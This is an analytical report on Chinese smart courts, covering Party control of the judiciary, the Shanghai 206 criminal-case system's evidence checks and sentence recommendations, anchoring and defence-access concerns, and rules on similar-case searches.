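# Smart courts in China and the export of automated adjudication

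## What a smart court is, and how Chinese courts answer to the Party

"Smart court" (智慧法院, *zhihui fayuan*) is the Chinese policy label for a court that runs its work on digital platforms and automates part of it. Human judges still hear the cases and sign the judgments. Software stores the files, checks evidence, retrieves earlier cases, suggests sentences, drafts text and monitors each judge's work. After judgment, other software helps to find and freeze a debtor's assets. The programme reaches civil, administrative and criminal courts across the country. It has drawn attention abroad because Chinese companies build networks and data centres in other states under the Digital Silk Road, the digital part of China's Belt and Road Initiative, and could in principle export court software too.

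Two official Chinese definitions of smart courts date from 2017, and neither includes a machine that decides cases. The Supreme People's Court (SPC), China's highest court, which also issues policy and binding interpretations for all lower courts, published the first in April. As translated in *Smart courts, smart justice* (Papagianneas, 2024), it says that smart courts handle all their business online, disclose the whole process as far as the law allows, and offer "all-round intelligent services". In July the State Council, China's cabinet, made smart courts part of national technology policy in its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan called for courts to combine trials, personnel, data applications, public disclosure and "dynamic monitoring" in an "integrated court data platform" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017), and to use AI for collecting evidence,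 analysing cases and reading legal documents. Its definition therefore covers managing judges as well as helping them.

### Police, prosecutors and judges

In an ordinary criminal case, the police investigate, the procuratorate (the state prosecutor) decides whether to approve an arrest and whether to bring charges, and the court then tries the defendant and passes sentence. In Chinese law, an arrest means formal custody before trial, which usually follows a shorter period of police detention. When the suspect is an official accused of corruption, a supervisory commission, which works jointly with the Party's disciplinary apparatus, conducts the investigation instead of the police.

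The procuratorate also supervises whether the police and the courts act lawfully, a power that would surprise lawyers from many other countries. According to the Supreme People's Procuratorate's annual report to the legislature, *最高人民检察院工作报告* (2026), prosecutors made police drop 44,000 cases in 2025 that they should not have opened. Prosecutors also sent courts 11,000 opinions on unlawful conduct in criminal trials, and the courts accepted 96.6% of them. Criminal supervision cases rose again in the first half of 2026, according to the same body's *SPP Procuratorial Committee reviews case-handling quality and efficiency* (2026).

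Prosecutors do much of the sorting of suspects before a judge sees the file. In 2025 they approved the arrest of 664,000 people and refused it for 326,000; they charged 1.404 million and declined to charge 347,000. Minor crimes accounted for 85.2% of the people whose cases prosecutors concluded in 2025, according to 单 (2026) in the procuratorate's newspaper. Courts very rarely acquit (294 people in 2025). Papagianneas describes the courts as administratively weaker than the police, and adds that Chinese criminal proceedings tend to treat evidence as truth, which makes it hard for a judge to contest what the police submit.

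Plea leniency (认罪认罚从宽) shifts still more of the decision to the prosecutor. A suspect admits guilt, accepts the sentence the prosecutor recommends and signs a statement saying so, normally with a defence or duty lawyer present. In return, the suspect can expect a lighter punishment. When the legislature added the procedure to the Criminal Procedure Law in 2018, it said courts should generally adopt the prosecutor's charge and recommended sentence, except in cases such as when the defendant has committed no crime or pleaded involuntarily.

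In 2025, 84.8% of suspects took this route before trial. Defendants who did so accepted the first-instance judgment in 96.9% of cases. The Supreme People's Procuratorate says this is 33.4 percentage points above the rate in other cases and presents it as a sign that leniency settles disputes. That may be true, but people who have agreed to a sentence in advance have little left to appeal against, and the figure doesn't measure how freely they agreed. Because the sentence is agreed before trial, a program that suggests one to a prosecutor can virtually decide the outcome before any judge has exercised judicial discretion, that is, chosen within the range of outcomes the law allows.

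### Courts that apply rules and serve priorities

Criminal cases are a small part of the courts' load. The Supreme People's Court's annual report, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026), lists 37.486 million trial and enforcement cases accepted in 2025. Criminal matters made up 4.3% of the cases concluded, compared with 62% for civil and commercial disputes and 29% for enforcement. Most of this work is routine, and a single judge decides it by applying the rules.

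Courts also have a political task, which is to keep society stable and carry out central policy. *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) describes this combination of legal and political tasks using two terms from Ernst Fraenkel's 1941 study of Nazi Germany. In the "normative state", officials follow legal rules and people can predict what will happen to them. In the "prerogative state", political leaders set the rules aside when they think their vital interests are at stake. On this account, China's party-state leaves ordinary conflicts to the law but keeps the option to intervene. The two tasks conflict in practice. Courts have sometimes changed a decision when litigants protested or threatened to, because judges and their superiors fear unrest.

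Party leadership is built into the structure of the courts. Zhang Jun, the SPC's president, is also its Party secretary. *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II* (Zhu 2026) records that Xi Jinping and other Party leaders commented on a draft of the 2026 work report before Zhang delivered it. In 2025 the Party Centre issued its own Opinions on court work, which carry more authority than the SPC's five-year reform outline. Central Party inspectors also examine the SPC's Party group, as the Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Central Inspection Group Inspects the Supreme People's Court* describes in detail. Party influence does not require an official to call a judge, because court presidents and division chiefs are Party members with political responsibilities of their own, which they take into account when they supervise sensitive cases.

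### The judicial responsibility reform

Until the mid-2010s, a judgment took effect only after a court leader had signed it, so leaders could change the result of cases they had not heard. A judge or panel first drafted the decision. Difficult cases then went to a meeting of the division, and some went on to the court's adjudication committee. The procedure was opaque, and it invited corruption and unlawful interference.

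The reform of 2014–15 ended court leaders' power to review, sign and issue judgments in cases they had not tried, and it reduced the role of adjudication committees. Judges could seek advice from new meetings of professional judges, but the advice was not binding. Anyone who intervened in a case had to leave a record of it. Judges became accountable for life for the quality of their decisions.

Empirical studies reviewed by Papagianneas found that individual judges gained considerable autonomy. A plausible explanation is that judges with lifelong liability have a reason to resist hints from superiors, who are themselves discouraged from hinting by having to leave a written record. Other researchers were more skeptical. In the courts they surveyed, leaders avoided being recorded because they still had enough power over judges' careers to deter anyone from making a record.

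When the SPC forbade sign-off in its 2015 Opinion, it also told leaders to be diligent in "trial supervision and management", especially in sensitive cases (the so-called Four Types). This power lets them monitor and question the handling of cases they are not trying. Leaders could not tell where supervision ended and illegal interference began, and some stopped supervising. In November 2021 the SPC listed what leaders may do: ask for progress reports, read the case material, sit in on hearings, ask the judge to reconsider, or send the case to a committee. One reason it gave for the list was that some courts had brought back the old approval system in all but name.

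Review by leaders has since returned to official favour. Zhang Jun promotes a practice called *yuehe* (阅核, roughly "read and check"), which he distinguishes from the old approval system. By the Supreme People's Court's count, court leaders reviewed 14.163 million cases this way in 2025, equal to almost two-fifths of the 36.2 million cases that courts concluded. It is therefore incomplete to say that Chinese judges no longer need sign-off, though the count does not measure how often a review changed the result.

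### Four kinds of tool

Other smart-court tools depend on digitised files. In 2016 the SPC told courts to create electronic files while a case is running, so that staff would not have to scan paper afterwards. According to SPC researchers, online litigation made up 18% of trials by the end of 2021, up 17 percentage points from 2016. Courts also added decisions to a public database, China Judgments Online, which held over 137 million of them by November 2022 and provides data for other programs. But from 2021 the SPC cut back what it publishes, and Luo and Kellogg, whose work Papagianneas cites, found large-scale removal of criminal and administrative cases. A tool trained on this incomplete database may give a skewed picture of what judges usually do, though a digital file does not itself narrow a judge's choices.

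Decision support gives the judge material or a suggestion. Faxin, a legal database the SPC launched in 2016, is an early national example. Its later version processes the electronic file, builds a "portrait" of the case and finds matching provisions and earlier decisions. The judge can ignore all of it, but people's judgments tend to shift towards a number or answer they have seen first, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

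Supervision tools are for the judge's superiors. They log procedural steps, let court leaders follow each subordinate's workload and send warnings when a deadline is near. In its plan for 2019–2023, the SPC claimed that every court in the country was already fully recording and monitoring case information. The plan's drafters described the goal as a "digital iron cage" around judges.

Older drafting tools fill in templates, while newer ones use a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on large amounts of text and can summarise, answer questions and draft. Drafting tools can overlap with tools for supervising judges. The English edition of *中国法院信息化发展报告* (2017), a report on the digitisation of Chinese courts, credits automatic drafting with reducing judges' workload and, in the same passage, describes it as "a kind of silent supervision" over them.

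### From the 2013 plan to "digital courts"

The SPC started the programme with a five-year plan for 2013–2017 and three public websites, one each for trial broadcasts, case progress and judgments. Zhou Qiang, then its president, brought the term "smart court" into the work report in 2016. A white paper that appeared in China Daily's *China issues white paper on judicial reform of Chinese courts* (2017) linked the "intelligent court" to "informatization version 3.0" and to a further plan for 2016–2020. On 12 April 2017 the SPC called on all courts to speed up the work. Many turned to private firms. Jamestown Foundation's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems* gives the example of an AI assistant judge that Alibaba developed and a district court in Hangzhou introduced in September 2019. Hangzhou also opened an internet court in 2017 for disputes that arise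 online, and Beijing and Guangzhou followed in 2018.

Smart courts developed through local experiments, so their systems varied from place to place. In the 2019–2023 plan, the SPC complained of poor technical standards, a missing legal framework, courts that built systems without really using them, and weak data exchange between departments. National rules for online litigation, online mediation and the running of smart courts followed in 2021 and 2022, and in December 2022 the SPC issued Opinions that confine judicial AI to an assisting role. Officials had already announced a "fourth generation" of smart court for 2025, according to The Star's *China’s courts use data analytics and blockchain evidence storage* (2021).

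The vocabulary changed under Zhang Jun. In *What's New in the 2024 Supreme People's Court report*, Finder and Zhu noticed that "smart courts" appeared to have dropped out of the March 2024 work report, in which the SPC wrote of "digital courts" (数字法院). Backer (2025), in *Smart Court, Smarter Party*, suggests that the old name had become associated with fears that people would end up serving technology, though this is a commentator's inference. The courts kept building these systems despite the change of name. They have had an AI platform to help judges since December 2024, and in its 2025 Opinions the Party Centre called for a single system, "one network" (一张网), to replace the separate ones local courts had built.

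By March 2026, pilots of that network had run for more than six months in eight jurisdictions, including Zhejiang, Sichuan and Henan. The SPC reported that appeal and retrial rates there were better than the national average, but it didn't compare the same courts before and after the pilots, so the software may not have caused the difference. The network's stated purpose is to move management from supervision after the event to warnings during a case and prevention beforehand. Zhang told the legislature that month that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, which Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) treated as a red line. His work plan for 2026 nevertheless includes building digital courts faster.

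### Relief for judges or control over them

Officials justify the programme by heavy caseloads and inconsistent judging, and there is evidence of both problems. Judges handled an average of 357 cases each in 2023, up from 187 in 2017, according to figures that Finder and Zhu take from the work report. In 2026 the SPC still listed too many cases for too few judges among its problems. Staff of the Jiangxi high court cited inconsistent rulings and long delays as their reasons for building a new platform. Papagianneas finds in the official documents a further motive, the belief that computers are more objective than people and can make judging more "scientific". The programme did not reduce the workload at first, and it may not have done so since. Digitisation initially added work because staff had to scan paper files by hand.

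Papagianneas himself stresses central control. He argues that the software resolves a tension left by the responsibility reform, because it protects ordinary judges in ordinary cases while helping court leaders pick out the few cases in which they want to intervene. Stern and colleagues, whom he cites, expect constant surveillance to make judges cautious and reluctant to stray from the average decision. There is strong evidence that the systems were designed for control, but weaker evidence that they have this effect. Papagianneas worked mainly from reports that court officials wrote for other officials, and he did not study how judges use the systems. Central control also faces obstacles. Police and prosecutors have pushed back against extra work, data are held in separate systems, and he thinks local courts have reasons to withhold their data from higher authorities.

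Zheng, in *China's Grand Design of People's Smart Courts*, finds two purposes in smart courts, tighter hierarchy and better formal quality of law, and this seems the sounder account. Both purposes need much the same information. To make similar cases end alike, court leaders have to know how each judge decides, and once they know, they can act on it. The State Council wanted personnel data on the same platform as trials, which caseload alone does not explain. But control alone does not explain why 95% of courts, by the SPC's figures, built digital service halls for litigants. The effect of any single tool therefore depends a good deal on who sees its output. A list of earlier cases that only the judge reads leaves discretion largely intact. If the division chief receives an alert whenever the judge departs from that list, the judge keeps the same legal freedom but has to expect a superior's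 questions about using it.

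## Shanghai's 206 system: checking evidence and recommending sentences

Police, prosecutors and judges in Shanghai share a program for working on criminal cases that defence lawyers cannot use. It is officially named the Shanghai Intelligent Assistance System for Criminal Cases but is usually called the 206 system. The program checks whether the evidence in a file is complete, scores the danger of releasing a suspect, retrieves similar cases and recommends a sentence. *Access to technology, access to justice* (Wu and Lin, 2025) examines how prosecutors and judges use it at three points in a case. Much of what outsiders know about the system's effects comes from this study, because most other figures come from the officials who built it.

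### Who built it and for which crimes

The 206 system seems to be named after 6 February 2017, when Meng Jianzhu, who headed the Party commission in charge of the police, procuratorates and courts, visited the Shanghai High People's Court and gave it the task of developing software for criminal cases. Cui (2017), writing as the court's president, describes the project in *“Artificial Intelligence” Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative*. The court worked with the city's police and procuratorate and with iFlytek, a Chinese AI company. More than 400 officials advised about 300 iFlytek staff on the legal standards that the code should follow, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *China*, a survey of AI in Chinese criminal justice.

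A pilot of the system began on 3 May 2017 in six courts, six procuratorates and thirteen police units. It covered intentional homicide, theft, telecom fraud and the illegal taking of deposits from the public. China Daily reported that by January 2019 the system held evidence guides for 102 common types of case. Three months later the Shanghai Law Society, whose president by then was Cui, said the system had helped with more than 31,000 cases (Xinhua, *Shanghai improves legal practice with intelligent system*, 2019). The system is now in its fourth version, and Anhui, Guizhou, Henan and other provinces have adopted similar ones from iFlytek.

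Officials presented the project as a remedy for wrongful convictions, 34 of which Chinese courts had overturned since 2013, according to the Supreme People's Court. In *AI takes a look at legal evidence*, Zhou (2017) quotes Cui as wanting the software to hold every case to the same standard of evidence and to find gaps and contradictions in time for officials to act on them. Cui also hoped that it would "curb subjectivity and randomness in case handling". This is a different aim, because a judge's subjectivity may work in the defendant's favour, while a missing fingerprint report that nobody notices can only hurt the defendant.

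The "AI prosecutor" that made headlines in 2021 is separate from the 206 system. Its developers trained it on more than 17,000 cases to choose a charge for Shanghai's eight most common crimes. The Korea Times (2021) reported that 206 would assess the evidence afterwards.

### A theft case, from the police station to the court

When police suspect a man of stealing phones from a shop, the officer in charge opens the case in the system and gets a list of the evidence that a theft file needs. There are separate lists for opening a case, arresting the suspect, ending the investigation, bringing charges and holding the trial. Legal officials drew them up from old files. A Shanghai judge told Zhou that for homicide, intentional injury, robbery and kidnapping, the officials used nearly 600 major cases and settled on 30 indispensable pieces of evidence and 235 standards for verifying them. By October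 2017 there were 1,039 standards for seven offences, including theft. Much of the system is therefore a checklist that lawyers wrote. Technicians also trained it on 17,000 documents from earlier cases, including notices asking police to reinvestigate, to recognise faulty files.

As the file grows, the software turns scanned pages into text and picks out times, places, people, conduct and consequences. It can then compare documents. *Shanghai uses artificial intelligence system to streamline justice* (Wang, 2019) quotes the law professor Ma Changshan as saying that a suspect may confess several times and that the system immediately detects contradictions between the statements. If a suspect first says he took phones from a counter and later says he took them from a storeroom, the officer sees an alert. The program can't determine which version is true, and the alert doesn't exclude anything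 from the file.

The police now want to keep him in custody, so they ask the procuratorate to approve an arrest. The law requires evidence of a crime, a likely prison sentence and a danger, such as flight or interference with witnesses, that bail could not prevent. Danger is the vaguest of these conditions, and *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System* (Guo and Yang, 2025) describes several places' attempts to quantify it. The Shanghai High People's Court developed a scale with 32 indicators. Officials enter the suspect's details, a model returns a score and a risk level, and an official makes the decision. Prosecutors in Yuncheng, in Shanxi province, use 60 indicators and a district of Guangzhou uses 43, which suggests that there is no agreed definition of dangerousness. Guo and Yang add that no data clearly show that such systems are more accurate than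 the officials they assist. Wu and Lin, however, think that 206 appears to reduce arbitrary detention.

Once the police have finished, the prosecutor enters the details of the case and receives similar cases and a suggested sentence. Wu and Lin explain in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, a summary of their research, that the software learned from past verdicts and weighs more than 50 variables. These include the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven him.

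Its exact formula is secret, but the arithmetic of Chinese sentencing is not. *Adaptive Sentencing Prediction with Guaranteed Accuracy and Legal Interpretability* (2025) describes a method with three main stages, in which the judge sets a starting point, works out a baseline from the circumstances of the crime and then arrives at the final sentence. National guidelines attach percentages to many circumstances. Shi (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Sentencing in Chinese Criminal Justice*, gives a worked example from Little Judge Bao, a commercial program that does the same sort of calculation. The baseline in the example is 66 to 69 months. One month more for the large sum involved makes 67 to 70. The program then applies a reduction, *D*, for pleading guilty, confessing and paying compensation:

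recommended sentence = (baseline + increases) × (1 − *D*)

The program set *D* at 60%, the maximum reduction, and displayed a range of 27 to 28 months. The guidelines in this example allow any reduction from 0 to 60%, so a judge could lawfully arrive at any sentence between about 27 and 70 months. Users can change the percentage, and the program's choice favors this defendant, but most of the judge's discretion in the case lay in setting that percentage.

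In Shanghai, the prosecutor may show the suspect the system's prediction during the plea negotiation. In Wu and Lin's example, the prosecutor says that the AI system predicts a sentence of three to five years, and offers to recommend the lower end if the suspect pleads guilty now. The suspect cannot check the prediction. If he accepts, he signs, and the recommendation goes to court with the file.

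The judge can consult the sentencing reference in the same system. Judges first used 206 in the courtroom in January 2019. There it transcribes speech and shows evidence on the parties' screens when someone asks for it aloud. Shi points out that judges have no duty to adopt a sentence that software suggests, and Guo and Yang class the Shanghai system as decision support that leaves the final decision to the judge. Yicai Global's *Chinese Courts Are Working to Introduce AI Into Their Case Handling Systems* quotes an official who expected more of the system in 2017. He said judges used to rule on what they saw in court and how they understood the law, but "now they may need AI ...".

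### Faster cases and more accepted recommendations

Wu and Lin combined fieldwork with what they describe as exclusive data from Shanghai's procuratorate. Cases that officials processed with AI support took 23% less time to complete. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentence recommendations that prosecutors made with the system's help, compared with 65.6% of those made without it.

These differences are large, but it is hard to tell how much of them the software caused. Wu and Lin's summary gives no sample size, time period, or reason why prosecutors used the system in some cases and not in others. If they used it mainly for shoplifting and drunk driving, those cases would have finished sooner anyway, and judges would have had less reason to disagree with the recommended sentence. Cases with AI support may also be more recent on average, and prosecutors and judges may have come to agree more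 often over the years for other reasons.

The share of guilty pleas matters even more, because Article 201 of the Criminal Procedure Law already steers courts towards the prosecutor's recommendation in plea leniency cases. If the AI group contained more of these cases, the rule would raise its acceptance rate. Sun Changyong, a law professor in Shanghai, wants the legislature to repeal the rule. In *论废止认罪认罚案件量刑建议的“一般应当采纳”条款* (2025), he argues that it breaches the separation between prosecuting and judging, and describes the disputes it has caused between courts and procuratorates. A convincing comparison of acceptance rates would match cases by offence, plea and year, or follow the same offices before and after they began using the system.

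Even if the software did raise the acceptance rate, the sentences may not have improved. A program that learns from past verdicts in effect predicts what judges will do. Prosecutors who use it should recommend sentences closer to what the judge had in mind, so the judge will accept more of them without deferring to anyone. That would make sentencing more consistent and spare defendants some unpleasant surprises at trial. But the acceptance rate would then measure agreement with earlier practice, including any faults in that practice. Wu and Lin warn that a system trained on biased decisions may entrench the bias.

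Judges may also be deferring to prosecutors. A prosecutor's recommendation has more authority if it comes from a system that a court commissioned, and a judge with too many cases saves time by agreeing. A problem specific to 206 is that prosecutors and judges can both consult it. When a judge finds that the prosecutor's recommendation matches the system's sentencing reference, they may match only because both came from 206. Acceptance rates cannot distinguish these effects from accurate prediction of what judges would have decided on their own.

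American research suggests that judges do not automatically defer to algorithms. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of studies on judges and algorithms, reports that judges in one experiment followed the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk tool, 70% of the time. Other studies in the review found that judges often overrode such tools. In a sample of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they were good at picking out the relevant facts from additional information about the case. A court can therefore make worse decisions when its better judges defer. But American judges do not work under Article 201, and this research mostly concerns release before trial, so it is weak evidence of how often a judge in Shanghai would reject a recommendation.

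Shi gives a Chinese example of what a list of factors can miss. Zhao Chunhua ran a stall in a park where visitors shot at balloons with toy guns. A court sentenced her to three and a half years in prison for illegal gun possession. The appeal court upheld the conviction but gave her a suspended three-year term. No software was involved, and the first court's mistake was applying fixed rules to a case they did not fit. A program trained on ordinary gun cases could easily have recommended the same sentence.

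### The pull of the first number

Wu and Lin draw three concerns from their fieldwork, the first of which is anchoring. They report that prosecutors who see the system's recommendation before forming a view find it very hard to depart from, even when the facts of the case would justify a different sentence.

Experiments elsewhere make this plausible. In the best known, from 2006, Englich and colleagues asked experienced legal professionals to decide on sentences after seeing a random number. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes one version in which the participants threw two dice themselves, and their sentences still moved towards the result. Unlike a dice roll, a recommendation from 206 contains some information about the crime, so it is reasonable for a prosecutor to give it weight. This makes it harder to say when a prosecutor has given it too much.

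Wu and Lin describe the effect in prosecutors. In a separate study of judges, Lin and Ma (2018) found that the procuratorate's recommendation anchors the court's decision on prison terms, fines and periods of probation. Their finding concerns recommendations in general, not software. Together, the two studies suggest that a figure from the system could influence the judge through the prosecutor's recommendation, and the judge may never learn where the figure came from. This remains an inference, though a fairly strong one, because nobody seems to have followed a set of cases through both steps. The suspect may be anchored too. After hearing "three to five years", he is likely to see three as lenient, whether or not a court would have given him five.

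As a safeguard, Wu and Lin propose that judges form an initial opinion before they consult the AI. This is sensible and easy to adopt, but in plea cases it would come too late, after the accused has agreed to the sentence. The rule would do more good if it also applied to prosecutors, because the anchoring Wu and Lin observed was among prosecutors. It would work better still if officials had to enter a provisional sentence before the system displayed its own. Supervisors and researchers could then see how often officials changed their minds and in which direction, which acceptance rates don't show. However, busy officials might enter any figure just to reach the next screen.

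### Who answers for a mistake

Wu and Lin's second concern is that the system makes it easy to pass on the blame for a wrong sentence. The fault could lie with the algorithm, the company that developed it, or the prosecutor or judge who relied on it. Guo and Yang similarly argue that because the law has not defined the legal status of AI decision models, it is hard for an injured person to identify who is responsible.

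This runs against the judicial responsibility reform. The judge still signs the judgment and remains formally responsible for it, but lifelong liability may make the software's recommended sentence more attractive, because a judge who follows it can cite it if questioned rather than having to defend a personal assessment. Blame-shifting and anchoring therefore both push judges toward the recommendation, and even a judge with no faith in the software might find it prudent to agree with it.

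### What the defence cannot see

The third concern, perhaps the most troubling to Wu and Lin, is that defence lawyers have no access to 206 and cannot challenge its algorithms. Often they do not know that the prosecutor has used it. Officials and developers do not disclose how it works, citing the trade secrets of the companies that supply the technology. Wu and Lin recommend giving the defence access to algorithmic tools.

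The imbalance matters most in plea negotiations. Guo and Yang point out that sentence bargaining assumes a defence with enough leverage to bargain, and they expect AI to widen an existing gap. A lawyer who could see the similar cases behind a prediction might show that they involved larger sums or repeat offenders. Without those cases, the lawyer can say only that the predicted sentence seems too high. Lin and Ma found that the presence of a defence lawyer may weaken the influence of the prosecutor's recommendation on the judge. A lawyer who knows nothing about the system is less able to counter that recommendation.

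The defence does see some of 206's output at trial, because the courtroom version displays evidence on each party's screen, but it does not see the system's sentence predictions or how 206 reached them. Lawyers can also enter the facts of a case into Little Judge Bao, which is open to anyone online, including defendants, and compare its estimate with the prosecutor's offer. This is useful, but the estimate comes from another company's system and cannot show why 206 reached a different one.

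Chinese legal scholars have proposed several remedies. Guo and Yang would give the accused a right to know when officials use AI, a say in whether they use it, access to the data and algorithms, an explanation and expert help. Liu's *Judicial Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which studies 206 as a threat to the balance between prosecution and defence, argues that courts should disclose algorithms and use AI to strengthen the parties as well as the state. Li Siyuan argues in *人工智能时代被告人质证权实现中的隐忧及其消解* (2022) that a defendant's right to challenge evidence should extend to data. Most defence lawyers could not read source code, so a printout of what the prosecutor saw would help many more of them. It would show the recommendation, the facts the prosecutor entered and the similar cases the system returned. This would reveal little about the algorithm, but it would let a lawyer spot an error in minutes.

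The prosecution's tools are still improving. A tender document from Shanghai Government Procurement, *检察法律监督通用认知基础语言模型子系统（2026年升级改造）建设项目采购需求*, sets out a 2026 upgrade of the language model that the city's prosecutors use. Its purposes include helping them handle cases.

### Whether evidence checks protect defendants

The evidence checks could help defendants more than anything else 206 does. If the theft file contains no proof of what the phones were worth, an alert at the arrest stage might keep the man out of custody. Contradictions between his statements might lead a prosecutor to ask what happened between the two interrogations. The system can also review whether officials followed legal procedure and record audio and video throughout, and both could expose coercion. The checks run before a judge sees the file, which is valuable because courts can rarely contest police evidence.

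Little has been reported about the system's results. Zhou reported in July 2017 that it had reviewed 60 cases over the past month and correctly identified 48 flaws in evidence. Cui gave figures of 65 cases and 48 flaws for the period up to the end of October. Either the trial added only five cases in over three months and the system found no flaws in them, or one of the dates is wrong. Neither Zhou nor Cui names a case in which the system exposed a forced confession or cleared a suspect. They also do not break the flaws down by type, so readers cannot tell how many were minor, such as a missing signature, and how many were serious, such as a false confession.

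One Shanghai police officer went further in 2019 and said that the software made it impossible for police to fabricate or omit evidence. This is hard to believe, because the program reads the documents that the police put into it. It can find a contradiction between two confessions, but not if officers have forced a suspect to repeat the same false story until the details match. Officers also know what the checklist requires, and the system supplies them with questions for interrogations. This will help honest officers produce better files, but it may also help dishonest officers make theirs more convincing.

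An older case from Anhui shows another limit, which is that prosecutors can dismiss the contradictions a program finds. Police interrogated Yu Yingsheng for seven days and nights without sleep, and he said they forced him to make up a story. In February 1997 a DNA test on semen from the victim's clothing did not match him. The prosecutor claimed that Yu had taken the semen from a discarded condom, according to the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *Wrongful Convictions Case*. A program like 206 should flag such a mismatch, but this prosecutor already knew about it and had explained it away. An alert would have helped Yu only if it had reached someone willing to act on it, such as his lawyer.

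The system also poses some risk to judges' discretion. Li worries about a "new statutory evidence" approach (新法定证据主义), which he thinks narrows defendants' rights. Under a strict version of this approach, fixed rules decide what counts as proof, and the judge's own assessment matters less. A file that passes every check may look proven, and a judge who still has doubts must then explain them despite a report that shows no flaws. A flaw may lead the police to drop the case, the prosecutor to exclude a confession, or an officer to go back and fill the gap. Filling the gap is good for the defendant only if the new evidence is genuine, and neither Cui nor Zhou reports how many of the 48 flaws led to each outcome.

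## Similar-case searches and warnings when a judge departs from them

Judges throughout China must look up earlier judgments in certain civil, administrative and criminal cases. Software does much of this work by retrieving judgments that resemble the case before the judge, which is called a similar-case search. In some courts, the software also compares the judge's draft with those judgments and issues a deviation alert if the draft differs too much from them.

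### Similar judgments for similar cases

The SPC has promoted "similar judgments for similar cases" (类案同判) since the judicial reforms of 2014–17. Du (2019), in *Similar Judgments for Similar Cases*, describes the goal as consistency with earlier decisions of the judge's own court and the court above it, and with other cases of guiding significance. According to Du, the SPC wanted consistency partly so that it could supervise trials effectively, and hoped AI would help achieve that consistency.

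Sentences for similar crimes used to differ widely between judges and between regions. The Criminal Law allows wide sentencing ranges. Rape, for example, carries three to ten years, or a longer term or even death if there are aggravating circumstances. Judges chose within such ranges largely by experience and often gave no reasons. Some regional differences are lawful, however, because provinces set their own monetary thresholds for certain economic crimes according to local incomes.

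The SPC first tried to narrow the differences with sentencing guidelines. It issued them for 15 common offences in 2013, added eight more in 2017 and revised them jointly with the Supreme People's Procuratorate in 2021. A confession can reduce a prison sentence by up to 20%, for example. Provinces add their own details. The company behind Little Judge Bao, the commercial calculator, says the tool uses only factors from these guidelines, which exclude gender and social status. A similar-case search draws on judges' past decisions, so it can cover situations that the guidelines leave out, but it also picks up habits that would never be written into a guideline.

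### When a judge must search

From 1 May 2017, the SPC required judges to look up how other courts had decided an issue, which many were already doing, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court to require prior case search* (2017). Some provinces then wrote their own rules. A commentary by Wang Yan and Sun Muran for the law firm Han Kun mentions Beijing's 2019 rules on discretion in civil cases and Jiangsu's compulsory search-report system, introduced in July 2020.

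The Supreme People's Court (SPC) issued national guidance two weeks after Jiangsu's rules. The guidance is not a judicial interpretation, the form in which the SPC lays down binding rules, according to *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (Supreme People's Court Monitor, 2020). *China: Supreme People's Court Issues Guidance on Similar-Case Searches* (Zhang, Law Library of Congress, 2020) sets out its main articles. A judge must search if someone has proposed sending the case to a meeting of professional judges or the adjudication committee, if the legal principles are unclear or unsettled, or if a court president or division head demands a search under their supervisory powers. The guidance also requires a search in "other relevant circumstances". An ordinary shoplifting case would normally need no search unless a court leader demanded one.

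The judge goes through the sources in this order:

1. Guiding Cases, which the SPC selects and edits
2. the SPC's typical cases and its own judgments
3. reference cases and judgments of the province's high court
4. judgments of the next higher court and of the judge's own court

A judge who finds a match in one category can stop searching. Except among Guiding Cases, judges should prefer decisions from the past three years. Only the top two categories are national, so a judge in Gansu who finds nothing in them turns to Gansu's own courts and never has to check how judges in Guangdong punish the same crime. The search duty should therefore make rulings within a province more consistent, but may do little to reduce differences between provinces.

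The consequences of departing from an earlier case depend on its rank. Judges "should refer to" a Guiding Case, in Zhang's translation, unless it conflicts with later law. The SPC's own English summary, *SPC issues guidance on case retrieval for consistency in legal decisions* (2020), uses the stricter phrase "comply with". Judges may consider other cases but need not follow them. If a prosecutor, party or lawyer cites a Guiding Case, the court must state in its judgment whether it referred to the case and why. It can answer other citations more informally. When earlier decisions contradict each other, the court may weigh the rank of the courts, the dates and whether an adjudication committee discussed the cases, according to Mondaq's *New Rules Like Cases Like Verdicts*.

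None of this gives judges a general duty to justify departing from ordinary similar cases. Courts often fail to respond even when a litigant cites a Guiding Case. Judges usually put their analysis of the search results in an internal part of the case file, which litigants and their lawyers cannot read.

Prosecutors in Beijing have a similar duty. The Beijing People's Procuratorate's 2023 guidelines on similar-case searches require a search when, for example, a planned decision may conflict with earlier final decisions of the same or a higher procuratorate, or when the defence submits similar judgments. These guidelines may affect more sentences than the rules for judges do, because judges usually accept what prosecutors recommend after a guilty plea.

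Searching for similar cases can be routine office work. Yuan (2022), in *How "Case Law" Works in the Chinese Courts*, recalls doing it as an intern in three courts, where a judge's assistant usually checked the results thoroughly before the judge saw them.

Since February 2024, judges have also had the People's Court Case Database, a collection of edited, SPC-approved cases. *Update on the People's Court Case Database* (Finder, 2024) counted 4,338 cases that December. Judges can use these reference cases in their reasoning but not as the basis of a judgment, and their use of the database counts in their performance evaluations. Finder asked a small, informal sample of experienced judges in major cities about the database. They found it helpful, but several said it held too few cases in any one area of law to allow comparison. One complained that the descriptions were too abstract and left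 out too many facts.

### How the software compares cases

Courts and companies generally don't publish the formulas behind these systems, but the usual method has a few basic steps. The program first turns each stored judgment into data. It extracts features such as the offence, the sum stolen, the number of victims and whether the defendant confessed. It may also convert the whole text into a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar content get similar numbers. It then does the same for the new case, compares it with the stored ones and ranks them by a score. A simplified score would be:

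similarity = (*w*₁ × *m*₁) + (*w*₂ × *m*₂) + … + (*w*ₙ × *m*ₙ)

Each *m* measures how closely two cases match on one feature, from 0 to 1, and each *w* is that feature's weight. The weights strongly affect which cases match. If the amount stolen counts ten times as much as repaying the victim, a thief who repaid everything will mostly match thieves who stole the same amount and kept it.

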